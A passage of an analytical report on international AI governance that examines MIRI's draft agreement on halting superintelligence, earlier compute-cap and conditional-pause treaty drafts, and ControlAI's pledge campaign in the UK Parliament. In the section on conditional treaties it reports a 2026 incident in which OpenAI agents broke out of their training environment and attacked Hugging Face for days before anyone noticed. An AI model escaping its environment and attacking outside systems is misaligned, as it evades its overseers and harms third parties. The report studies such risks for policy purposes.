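For these checks, the draft borrows from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear facilities with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. It also cites START I, under which each side shared the data its missiles transmitted during test flights. Nuclear inspectors have an easier job, because they can weigh uranium and measure how enriched it is, while a chip looks the same whether its work is legal or not. The IAEA is also a poor precedent for inspecting the United States and China, which, as recognised nuclear-weapon states, open only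 the civilian facilities they choose to offer.

### Watching the factories

New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Two or three firms make most of the specialized memory that AI chips need. Scher guessed that about three factories make all the processors for AI chips, so inspectors could record everything that leaves them. Under Article VI, a factory without adequate monitoring would have to stop making AI chips.

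Members could normally buy chips from each other, but both the United States and China would have to approve any sale of chipmaking machines. Chips last a few years, whereas a country that left the agreement with a chip factory could supply itself for much longer. The Executive Council could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, so that no country could build up a stockpile and then withdraw.

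The precedent is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. For 13 years, American and Soviet inspectors could watch the gates of certain missile factories, weigh large vehicles as they left and sometimes X-ray them. AI chips would be harder to track than INF missiles, which were many metres long, because a smuggler can carry a chip in a bag. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China is developing its own chip supply chain, so the system would depend on access to factories in China as well as Taiwan.

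### Researchers, spies and whistleblowers

Checking the research ban may be the hardest task. Article IX requires every member to have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punishes anyone who breaks the rules. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in selected organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and the agreement also restricts research at the biggest chip companies, which have around a million employees.

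Scher said that for this part of the plan his team would "throw a bunch of methods at the problem and hope that it works". He added that tracking people would help much less once AI systems did most of the research.

MIRI cites the International Science and Technology Center, which from 1994 helped former Soviet weapons scientists find peaceful work. The center is a useful model for helping AI researchers who lose their jobs, but it offered money to people whose employer had collapsed, whereas AI researchers would be giving up some of the best-paid jobs in the world under threat of punishment. In a footnote to the draft, MIRI suggests that governments might treat a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

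National intelligence services would supply much of the evidence, and the Technical Body would have no intelligence service of its own. Article X, which takes its wording from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, forbids members to interfere with each other's satellites and other surveillance, or to hide things from that surveillance. The Technical Body would pass everything it learned to the US and Chinese governments, and each would reach its own conclusions.

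The draft agreement would protect whistleblowers more strongly than nuclear safeguards do. Governments could not enforce confidentiality agreements against people who report violations, and members would have to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. This would help an engineer at a private company or one who had already left the country, but an engineer in a secret state project would have to evade the government that was supposed to protect them.

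If evidence pointed to a hidden data centre, a member could ask for a challenge inspection. The host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but no country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. The idea comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), but MIRI's version is easier to block. A CWC inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote to stop it, whereas the draft agreement requires every member of its Executive Council to agree. China and the United States could therefore each veto inspections on their own territory. Even under the CWC's stronger procedure, no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

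### Who can block a decision

The dispute procedure has the same difficulty. A country accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, half the time that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the explanation were unsatisfactory, the Executive Council could order extra monitoring, make the country give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action. But the council acts only by consensus, and Article III does not require an accused member to step aside, so neither the United States nor China could be found guilty without its own agreement.

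Scher and colleagues say they modelled the council on the IAEA's Board of Governors. That board has 35 members and can decide by majority, as it did in 2006 when it reported Iran to the UN Security Council although three members voted against. The draft agreement's council would have two members, so neither could outvote the other.

Other countries would have the opposite complaint, because they would host American and Chinese inspectors, and the two governments could investigate them and call for sanctions against them. Article XIV lets the council amend the agreement for everyone as soon as its own members agree, whereas an amendment to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) binds only the states that ratify it. Article VII also allows chips with a remote switch, which would let the council disable them if it could not verify their use. The two governments might therefore be able to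 turn off much of the world's AI hardware.

The two vetoes, and the council's power to dismiss the Technical Body's Director-General, would probably stop either the United States or China from using the system against the other. They would give India or France little protection if the United States and China agreed. Other strong powers would almost certainly demand seats on the council, but each new member would bring another veto.

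### Sanctions, sabotage and force

Since the council could not act against its founders, the agreement would ultimately depend on what members were prepared to do alone. Article XII lets any member take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement, whether or not the target has joined. These actions include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, a member must first try other means, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council.

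Under the article, an attacking state must explain publicly what it is targeting and when it will stop, limit harm to civilians where practical, and not use the attack to seize territory or overthrow a government. Other members promise not to retaliate against an attack that meets these conditions. The state does not need the Executive Council's permission beforehand, but the Council reviews afterward whether the attack was necessary and proportionate. Because of the consensus rule, the United States or China could also block a finding against its own attack.

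The draft cites as precedents the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's centrifuges, the American and Israeli air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, but the United States and China both do, so a strike by one on a data centre in the other could start a nuclear war. The precedents also may not show that such attacks work. Two months after the strikes on Iran, Scher said he did not think anyone knew yet how effective they had been.

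The legal basis is weak too. Article XII relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept that a state may act against an attack that is about to happen, but far fewer would extend this to a technology that another country is still developing. MIRI also cites Chapter VII of the Charter, under which the Security Council can authorise force, but the draft would allow force without that authorisation. Members' promise not to retaliate would also not bind a country that never joined, and such a country is the most likely target.

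Scher and colleagues reply that governments that understood the danger would consider force anyway, and that spelling out the rules makes deterrence clearer and abuse harder. MIRI has compared the coalition to a defensive military alliance. The argument is partly reasonable, since vague threats can be more dangerous than precise ones. It is more convincing for a small country outside the agreement than for the United States and China, because neither could be sure that the other would attack. Evidence about secret AI work would also often be ambiguous. A government might mistake a legal data centre for an illegal one, and the country it bombed might not wait for the council's review.

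Most countries outside the agreement would face economic pressure long before force. Members could not normally sell them AI chips or the machines to make them. Members would also need the Technical Body's permission to sell them ordinary processors made with 28-nanometre technology or better, which include the main chips in modern phones and laptops. These severe restrictions would probably be a better reason to join than the threat of visa bans. Non-members could still rent monitored chips over the internet, although the notes suggest that members might end this too. The draft's model is CoCom, the system of export controls that the Western bloc used against its main rival during the Cold War. Unlike CoCom, this system would need today's two main rivals to enforce it together.

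### Leaving the agreement

A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. During that year it would have to transfer its covered chips and advanced chipmaking equipment to a destination approved by the council, or make them permanently unusable. Even after leaving, it could face Protective Actions if it tried to build superintelligence.

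The wording about extraordinary events also appears in the NPT and the CWC, but those treaties do not require a departing state to surrender its equipment. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003, tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and kept its programme despite sanctions. The United States seems very unlikely to destroy every large AI data centre on its territory because it was leaving a treaty.

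A government determined to withdraw might not give notice. At MIRI's assumed speed, a site with 100,000 H100s could match the largest training runs of 2025 in about two months, and a site ten times larger could do so in six days. MIRI accepts that keeping chips in use shortens the warning time, and that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments destroyed the chips and the factories. It chose to preserve the benefits of existing AI and rely on good monitoring and a strong will to enforce the rules. It also mentions stronger options, including switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, or placing data centres in third countries. Both would make withdrawal harder, but the switches would also be an obvious target for hackers.

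### Consent in Washington and Beijing

Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept a halt, and they still say in the July 2026 conference version that the political will does not exist. MIRI replies with the policy-window argument, that political will can appear suddenly. Its staged plan also has the two countries test methods of monitoring chips before any binding limits apply. These tests would be worth doing even if the full agreement never followed, because they would show whether the methods work between governments that distrust each other.

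The US record on arms treaties is a reason for doubt. In 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48, partly because opponents doubted that anyone could detect small tests. The drafters cite the 1998 law that implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention as an example of Congress making private companies obey an arms treaty, but that law also allows the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. If Congress insisted on a similar exception for AI, China would surely want one too.

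In a memo updated in October 2026, MIRI collects statements by the Chinese government and prominent figures, and concludes that China has signalled a willingness to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017. This is MIRI's interpretation, and general support for international cooperation is easy for a government to express, whereas the draft agreement would require China to admit American inspectors to its data centres and let them interview its scientists. Scher also pointed out that AI is a far bigger business than the ozone-damaging chemicals that governments restricted under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and that AI, unlike chemical or nuclear weapons, is not yet universally regarded as dangerous.

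## Other draft treaties, from a global compute cap to a conditional pause

Other groups drafted treaties before MIRI did. Campaigners had published two treaty texts by November 2023, when the UK hosted the first international AI safety summit, and two more plans followed in 2024. Most of these proposals would be easier for governments to accept at the start than MIRI's agreement, because they either leave inspections to later negotiations or let development continue until somebody detects a danger.

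### A fixed worldwide cap

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a 14-article "Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence", which Miotti worked on with the policy researcher Akash Wasil. Its main provision is a Moratorium Threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. Article II requires governments to ban the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of any AI system above this threshold, civilian or military. Between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would have to show that they had safeguards such as outside audits and information security. Article II also bans human-level AI and superintelligence, regardless of how much computation went into them.

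MIRI's agreement later used the same cap, but Miotti's treaty would have been much more disruptive because it also covers possession and use. GPT-4, at an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, was already eight months old when the treaty appeared, so any government that ratified it would have had to take GPT-4 away from its users. Meta's largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of training text, would have stayed legal by a narrow margin:

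6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP

The Llama 3 model of the same size, released in 2024, used about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone who had downloaded it would break the law by keeping it. MIRI avoided this by letting people keep existing models.

A single H100 chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would reach the lower threshold of 10²¹ FLOP in about 29 days, so governments would have to regulate small university groups and some individuals. Article I also defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, whereas developers now train large models mostly with 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic. A company could argue that most of its training did not count, and the treaty has no conversion rule.

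Article IV, on emergencies, is the most useful part for a legislator today. Each government would have to prepare and regularly test a plan for detecting and stopping dangerous AI development, for example by halting a training run as it crosses the threshold or cutting off outside access to a dangerous model. But the article does not specify how often governments must run the tests, who would observe them or what happens to a country that fails. Article VIII would add a hotline between national leaders and require developers to report dangerous capabilities.

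Miotti lists the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) among the models for his draft. He does not mark which clauses he took from each, but some are easy to recognise. Article IX, a promise to negotiate in good faith to end an AI arms race, closely follows Article VI of the NPT. The withdrawal clause also follows the NPT's, but requires six months' notice instead of three. The list of forbidden activities resembles the one that opens the CWC, and the article on settling disputes uses much of the CWC's wording.

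Miotti's treaty, however, does not provide for inspectors. The NPT requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections, and the CWC set up its own inspectorate. Under Miotti's Articles V and VI, governments would report their own hardware and negotiate later about an international agency and independent investigators. A promise to negotiate can achieve little, as the nuclear powers in the NPT have been bound to pursue disarmament since 1970 and still have their weapons.

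Other clauses also need work. The treaty would take effect once any two countries had ratified it, even if neither had a large data centre. By comparison, the NPT needed 43 ratifications, including those of the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom, and the CWC needed 65. Governments would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap, but the treaty has no voting rule for changing it. Article XI misprints FLOP as "FLIP". Wasil invited others to strengthen the draft. No government is known to have taken it up.

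### A cap with a shared laboratory

Miotti also drew on the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC), published earlier in 2023. Its lead author, Tolga Bilge, was a master's student in mathematics with a strong record as a forecaster. His team called the treaty a first attempt at a concrete blueprint, in a press release that Content Engine reprinted as *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* (2023).

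TAISC would have combined a compute cap with a shared research centre. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) report in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could develop models above 10²³ FLOP, and that nobody could go above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The laboratory could have built a model about the size of GPT-4, but not a much larger one. Companies could not have trained even the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which runs on a good gaming computer and took about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP to train.

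The laboratory would give countries without large AI companies a reason to join, and safety researchers could study powerful models there without commercial deadlines. Supporters often compare it to CERN, the European physics laboratory. But CERN's founding convention requires it to publish its results, while an AI laboratory would have to keep its most dangerous models secret. Its members would probably quarrel over who could use those models, and the host government might be tempted to seize them. The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues themselves propose does not exempt international laboratories.

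In October 2023 the same team organised an open letter asking governments to set up a working group on a treaty at the UK summit. It called for a compute limit, a shared laboratory and a commission to monitor compliance. Signatories included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the Chinese AI governance researcher Yi Zeng and Luke Muehlhauser, who sat on the board of Anthropic. The governments at the summit instead signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognises the potential for catastrophic harm but contains no compute limit or plan for a treaty. AITreaty.org, the organisation behind the letter, later joined a coalition of ten groups that Guerreschi leads. The coalition wants an AI version of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control.

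### National licences first

In 2024, Miotti and Bilge wrote *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's plan, with Dave Kasten and James Newport. In the first phase, governments would pass national laws that ban superintelligence and require developers of powerful AI to get licences from a national regulator. The aim is to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. In the second phase, governments would create international institutions to apply the same limits everywhere. Only then would they work towards powerful AI that people could control. The plan describes policies in detail, but diplomats would still have to write the treaty.

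A country could start with national licences without waiting for its rivals, and its regulator would train the inspectors and collect the records that an international agency would later need. A regulator can also usually change licence conditions faster than a treaty conference can agree on a new threshold.

The gap between the two phases is dangerous because a strict licensing system would slow companies in one country while their competitors elsewhere continued. Scher and colleagues estimate a six-month American lead, which would leave very little time to negotiate international institutions.

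Governments could shorten the gap by agreeing on the later steps in advance. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, recommend a framework convention, a broad treaty that states fill in with more specific protocols. The convention would list the protocols at the outset and set a timetable for negotiating them. A timetable matters because binding protocols can take years to follow. The first binding emission targets under the 1992 climate convention, set in the Kyoto Protocol, took effect only in 2005.

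*A Narrow Path* also proposes bans that do not depend on measuring compute, including one on AI systems that can break out of their environment and another on AI that improves other AI. These bans are harder to check than a compute cap, but better algorithms do not make them obsolete. The first also applies much more directly to the Hugging Face attack of July 2026 than any limit on training does. ControlAI has since concentrated on the national part of the plan, through its pledge and the UK bill.

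### A pause that waits for a trigger

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, proposed its Conditional AI Safety Treaty in Time magazine in late 2024. Signatories, including at least the United States and China, could continue developing AI but would agree to halt potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control. The idea extends "if-then commitments", which Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other scientists had recommended earlier that year. Under such a commitment, a developer or government promises to take a particular step if tests find a particular dangerous ability.

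The Observatory thought a treaty that paused everything at once would be politically unacceptable to many people, since nobody knew how far away human-level AI was. It wrote that all existing AI was far below the level at which people might lose control. In a 2025 South China Morning Post article, it argued that a conditional treaty "solves the timing problem" because the limits would apply only when serious threats were close.

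Public AI safety institutes, which several governments have set up to test advanced models, would decide when that moment had come. In Scholefield and colleagues' more detailed procedure, the institutes would set a compute threshold, and developers would have to submit models above it for testing at intervals during training. The institutes would examine the models' internal workings as well as their answers, and might ask developers for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptably low. Private auditors would check security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make sure that development paused. The procedure is a page or two of recommendations, not treaty articles, and gives no figure for the compute threshold.

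Scholefield and colleagues do not settle who would bear the burden of proof. They write that the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden on the developer. In the next sentence they call for a pause if the institutes determine that the model does pose such a risk, which puts the burden on the institutes. The difference would matter whenever tests were inconclusive, as they often would be. The UK's institute said in 2024 that tests could not yet certify a system as safe. Small changes to the wording of a question can alter a model's score, and testers cannot anticipate every way a system might cause harm.

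Testing also gives stronger evidence of safety than of danger. The researcher Luca Righetti pointed out that a model that fails a test of biological knowledge is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon, but one that passes might still be useless to a beginner in a laboratory. He recommended tests whose results would convince a sceptical politician, such as a randomised trial of whether people without training could make a bioweapon with AI help. But such a trial takes months, and AI companies may release several new models in the meantime.

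The Observatory suggested that a developer could proceed if it showed that the chance of losing control of its model was below, for example, 0.002% a year, or one in 50,000. It called this the standard for nuclear reactors. Scholefield and colleagues cite a looser American goal for reactors, a chance of core damage below one in 10,000 a year. Engineers can estimate such figures for reactors because they have decades of data on how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody has comparable data on AI systems escaping control.

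A comparison with Hinton's own estimate shows how demanding the limit is. He has put the chance that advanced AI ends humanity within 30 years at 10 to 20%, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). If the risk were the same every year, the lower figure would mean:

1 − 0.9^(1/30) ≈ 0.0035, or 0.35% a year

That is about 175 times the Observatory's limit, though Hinton's figure covers all AI and the Observatory's applies to one model. Even so, an institute that shared his view would struggle to approve any leading model, so the conditional treaty would work as a ban. An institute that considered his estimate absurd might never order a pause. The limit also doesn't account for how risks add up. Fifty models that each met it exactly could together pose a risk of about 0.1% a year.

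The choice of the institutes as judges is also open to question. They are independent of AI companies, as the Observatory says, but they belong to governments that want their own companies to win. Each institute may also be able to examine secret details only of models built in its own country, so the American institute would judge American models, and other governments would have to trust the results. China had no single official institute in early 2025, though Scholefield and colleagues mention five organisations that together did similar work. The international network of institutes excluded China, and the Observatory wanted it included. In June 2025, the US government renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

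### Banning now or waiting for a sign

Developers passed the fixed limits in the older texts long ago. The last column of the table compares each ban with the largest training runs of 2025, estimated at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Text | Form | What it limits | Largest runs of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAISC (2023) | Blueprint in treaty style | Joint laboratory only above 10²³ FLOP, nobody above 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 20 times the ban |
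| Compute-cap treaty (2023) | 14 draft articles | Safeguards above 10²¹ FLOP, ban above 10²⁴ | 500 times the ban |
| *A Narrow Path* (2024) | Policy plan | Licences for powerful AI, and bans on certain abilities | Bans on abilities still apply |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (2024–25) | Recommendations | Tests above a threshold that institutes would set | No fixed number to exceed |

The drafters also disagreed widely about how much compute should trigger regulation. In the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, the threshold ranges from Miotti's 10²¹ FLOP to the 10²⁵ FLOP that PauseAI suggested in its treaty proposal, a 10,000-fold difference.

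A conditional treaty avoids this argument at first. If dangerous AI is ten years off, a standing ban would also sacrifice up to ten years of progress in general-purpose AI, including medical and scientific benefits, while a conditional treaty would sacrifice almost none until the tenth year. But if the institutes missed the sign, the conditional treaty would not trigger a pause when it was needed. The choice therefore depends on how likely the institutes are to miss the sign, and on how bad a late pause would be compared with an early one.

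KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the second question has an obvious answer. She considers the harm from too much regulation minuscule compared with the harm from too little, and thinks people would restart AI development after a halt because its benefits are so attractive. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, disagrees, arguing that AI progress depends on a huge flow of investment that would be hard to restore once it stopped. A pause would therefore probably become a long decline, and wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction. If investment is that hard to restore, a conditional treaty has the same problem as a standing ban, since a pause that starts later could also drive investors away for good. Investors might even leave before a pause began, once they knew that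 a test result could stop the industry.

An incident in 2026 suggests that developers and safety institutes might not notice the sign in time. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* reports that OpenAI's agents broke out of their training environment during an exercise and attacked Hugging Face over several days. Nobody noticed until Hugging Face raised the alarm. Safety institutes depend heavily on what developers tell them, and in this case OpenAI did not know. Because the breakout happened during an exercise, a treaty that relies on tests also needs much more secure places to run them.

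The attack might not have triggered a pause. Supporters of a pause could have argued that agents acting outside their developer's control, even for a few days, were the danger the treaty describes. OpenAI could have replied that it stopped the agents and that hacking a company is far from escaping human control permanently. Without a written definition, the institutes would have had to settle the question under pressure from their governments and the companies.

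Nine of the 12 leading AI companies had set their own thresholds for when a model would require extra caution, but The Korea Times notes that they had no common benchmark. The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* says that companies moved their thresholds as competition grew. This partly supports the Observatory, because a treaty would take the decision away from companies. But governments compete too, and a government whose companies were ahead would have a strong reason to find that their newest model was still just below the limit.

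The reaction to the July attack is more encouraging for the conditional approach. Within weeks, President Trump raised the possibility of further controls and more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition, according to Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI’s model going rogue*. A visible incident can evidently create some of the will that a standing ban lacks today. But the signers asked for "technical and governance tools" to buy time, so they thought those tools were still missing.

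Without them, a pause would start slowly, since even under MIRI's timetable, bringing chips under supervision would take months. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026 over the risks of AI, told Fox News that some people in the field thought AI could begin to do its own research within six months. If they are roughly right, governments that waited for a trigger before registering chips would probably be too late. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes building a "Compute Pause Button" in advance, which could stop training runs beyond a critical size.

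A serious conditional treaty would therefore need chip registers, inspections and secure testing from its first day. Scholefield and colleagues recommend most of these, including on-site inspections. Such a treaty would let companies train larger models than MIRI's agreement does, but the United States and China would still have to let outsiders into their data centres, one of the concessions they are least likely to make.

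The Korea Times instead suggests slowing down first and using the time to build systems for detecting secret projects, testing for dangerous abilities and monitoring incidents. The evidence from 2026 favours this over waiting for a sign that institutes are not yet equipped to recognise. A conditional treaty could move in the same direction if it were reworded so that training above the compute threshold stopped automatically at fixed points and resumed only after the institutes had approved it. A missed or ambiguous sign would then delay a model instead of allowing its training to continue.

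## ControlAI's pledge campaign in the UK Parliament

None of these treaties can begin until a government wants one. ControlAI started with a much smaller request. Since late 2024, it has been asking British legislators to sign a statement of three short paragraphs that commits them to very little. More than 125 have signed, which makes it the group's best-supported text.

### What a signer endorses

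The first paragraph of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They did so in 2023, and a politician can acknowledge this without sharing their fear. The second paragraph contrasts specialised AI, which helps science, medicine and public services, with superintelligent systems, which "would compromise national and global security". In the third, signers ask the UK to deliver on its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems.

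The promise comes from Labour's 2024 election manifesto, as a Labour supporter of the statement notes in the LabourList article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*. Labour MPs who sign are therefore mostly asking the government to keep its promise, while opposition MPs can sign to point out that it hasn't done so.

The statement does not include a ban, a pause or a treaty. It also does not define superintelligence or specify a regulator or compute threshold. A minister could claim to have satisfied it with a modest law, such as one requiring companies to let the government's AI Security Institute test their models before release.

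ControlAI wants a ban on superintelligence, which goes well beyond the original statement. García Martínez, who leads the group's work with UK parliamentarians, explains in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the statement was meant to build a coalition. Once parliamentarians understood the problem, her team moved on to the case for prohibition. Signing the original statement did not mean endorsing a ban, but ControlAI's publicity makes this easy to miss. In August 2026, the group's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, displayed the number of supporters just below a call to prohibit superintelligence.

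Some signers want a ban, while others have different priorities. The LabourList writer had also signed a separate open letter for an international prohibition. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, describes the Labour peer Baroness Berger as leading the charge for the campaign. She told him that success for her would be serious investment in British AI, formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, and guardrails.

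### From a cold email to a signature

ControlAI described its method to lgonza as a funnel with five steps: cold outreach, a briefing, a signature, a public statement and action in Parliament. It had no contacts in Parliament when it began. lgonza writes that the outreach began in December 2024, but García Martínez writes that the first briefings took place in September and systematic ones in November.

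García Martínez started by looking for members who already had an interest in AI, but this was slow, so she wrote to members widely and kept following up. Many agreed to meet her because they had nobody else to ask about AI. MPs typically have three to five staff, many of whom deal mainly with constituency work, and some peers have none. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), she estimated that 80 to 85% of the parliamentarians she had met were only somewhat familiar with AI.

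Briefings lasted about 45 minutes, and two people from ControlAI usually attended. García Martínez found that if she opened with her own claim that AI could cause extinction, she had to prove it on the spot. She so recommends handing over the 2023 warning and letting the politician read the signatories' names, which include the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. She would then explain that developers train AI systems instead of programming them line by line, and so understand little of how they work. She also brought newspaper articles and a YouGov poll, conducted with ControlAI, in which 87% of respondents wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. She then asked the politician to sign the pledge, and often to introduce her to a colleague.

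Staffers and MPs who saw the statement early on told ControlAI that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". ControlAI kept the word, and a third of the lawmakers García Martínez had met by May 2025 signed. lgonza later put the success rate at 48.5% among politicians who had not supported the campaign before their meeting.

That figure suggests that meetings explain only part of the total. lgonza attributes the 125 signatures to more than 160 meetings, but 48.5% of 160 is about 78. Unless there were many more meetings, around 47 people must have signed by email or before their meeting started. This fits García Martínez's account, in which the first ten supporters were the hardest to find, the next 30 or 40 came steadily through briefings, and supporters then began to bring in their colleagues. lgonza credits only 5 to 10 signatures to the more than 10,000 emails sent by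 ControlAI's British subscribers.

### How many signed, and who they were

| Date | UK signers |
|---|---|
| Early November 2025 | 85 |
| 11 November 2025 | 90 |
| 11 December 2025 | Over 100 |
| 5 May 2026 | 125 |
| 21 August 2026 | Over 125 |

The November figures come from posts by ControlAI (2025), and the December figure comes from California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*.

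Early in 2026, García Martínez wrote that the message was spreading increasingly fast, but ControlAI was already gaining signatures more slowly. It gained about 15 in the five weeks before it passed 100, or about three a week. The next 25 took about 21 weeks, or just over one a week. The published total then barely moved, even after the Hugging Face attack in July. ControlAI may have stopped pursuing signatures once it had an amendment and a bill to promote, or it may have run out of parliamentarians who were easy to persuade.

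Of the 125 signers in May, 93 sat at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The House of Commons has 650 members and the House of Lords had roughly 830, so the Westminster share was:

93 ÷ (650 + 830) ≈ 0.063, or about 6%

lgonza gives a higher figure, 8.9% of all parliamentarians, without showing the calculation. It looks as though the 8.9% includes the devolved signers but leaves their colleagues out of the total. With all 279 devolved seats added to the total, the share is about 7%.

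Scotland and Wales also held elections on 7 May 2026, two days after this count. Of the 32 signers ControlAI listed from devolved legislatures, 25 sat in those two parliaments, so some of the supporters it still counted in August may no longer have been legislators.

The list from May has 120 names, 44 of them MPs. Of these MPs, 25 were elected for Labour, five for the Scottish National Party, four each for Plaid Cymru and the Greens, three for the Conservatives, and one each for the Liberal Democrats, the Alliance Party and the SDLP. The support is cross-party, but it is strongest in the parties with the least power in Parliament. Every Plaid MP and every Green elected in 2024 signed, compared with about 6% of Labour MPs and fewer than 3% of Conservatives. The 44 peers are more evenly spread across parties, and Conservatives are the largest group.

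Many signers have held high office. They include former defence secretary Lord Browne, former AI minister Viscount Camrose, former head of the civil service Lord Butler, and former First Minister of Northern Ireland Baroness Foster. Journalists and people in government listen to such figures. But apparently none of the Westminster signers was a serving minister in May, so none could commit the government to a bill.

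### A comparison with eight other campaigns

ControlAI's 125 signatures in 16 months need to be judged against what other campaigns have achieved. In the study on the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author compare ControlAI with eight British campaigns and conclude that further funding for ControlAI is among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI had the chance to comment on their draft.

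The eight campaigns were chosen for variety in method, size and political setting. All are well known and fairly successful, which makes the comparison more demanding. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign collected pledges from 1,152 local councillors and Greenpeace from 223,737 voters, rather than from parliamentarians. The table shows the other six, with yearly rates calculated from lgonza's totals.

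| Campaign | What legislators did | Total | Per year | Per year for each full-time advocate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Signed the statement | 125 in 16 months | 94 | 31 |
| People's Pledge | Backed an EU referendum | 87 in 12 months | 87 | 17–29 |
| Zero Hour | Backed a climate and nature bill | 246 in 5.5 years | 45 | 22–45 |
| The Big Ask | Signed a motion for a climate law | 412 in 3.5 years | 118 | 6–12 |
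| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Signed open letters | About 50 in 3 years | 17 | 8–33 |
| Conservative Environment Network | Joined a caucus | 130 at its peak, over 15 years | 9 | 2–3 |
| Results UK | Joined groups on international development | 375 in 40 years | 9 | 1–2 |

lgonza concludes that ControlAI is among the fastest and most efficient of these campaigns. The raw totals support that, but they do not count the same people. ControlAI's total includes members of devolved legislatures and the Lords, while the People's Pledge counted only MPs. By lgonza's account, ControlAI's Westminster signers were split almost equally between the two houses, which means about 47 MPs, or 35 a year. Zero Hour's 192 MPs over five and a half years also come to 35 a year, and they backed a particular bill, which is a bigger commitment. The People's Pledge recruited MPs more than twice as fast.

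lgonza writes that ControlAI's briefings won more supporters per advocate than Zero Hour's grassroots method, but ControlAI's figure of 31 falls in the middle of Zero Hour's range. If ControlAI's campaign began in September 2024, as García Martínez writes, its rate drops from 94 signatures a year to 75. The study also understates the Big Ask's rate, because it spreads the signatures over the whole campaign up to the passing of the Climate Change Act. Motions of this kind lapse at the end of a parliamentary session, so the 412 MPs must have signed within about 18 months, a rate of roughly 275 a year.

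On the other hand, ControlAI started with much less support. Boris Johnson signed the People's Pledge within ten days of its launch, and 61% of the public already wanted a referendum. Zero Hour began after Parliament had declared a climate emergency. The only sitting legislator anywhere who lgonza could find had signed a public statement about extinction risk from AI before ControlAI's campaign was the US congressman Ted Lieu. ControlAI therefore recruited at a pace that is ordinary for a good campaign but surprising for this issue.

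lgonza is open about the study's limits. Nobody knows how many signers would have reached the same view without a briefing, and a signature is not a vote. Support can also disappear. The Conservative Environment Network fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 after the 2024 election. The two campaigns that helped to change the law or the constitution, the Big Ask and the People's Pledge, also built support among the public, which briefings alone do not do.

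### Two debates in the House of Lords

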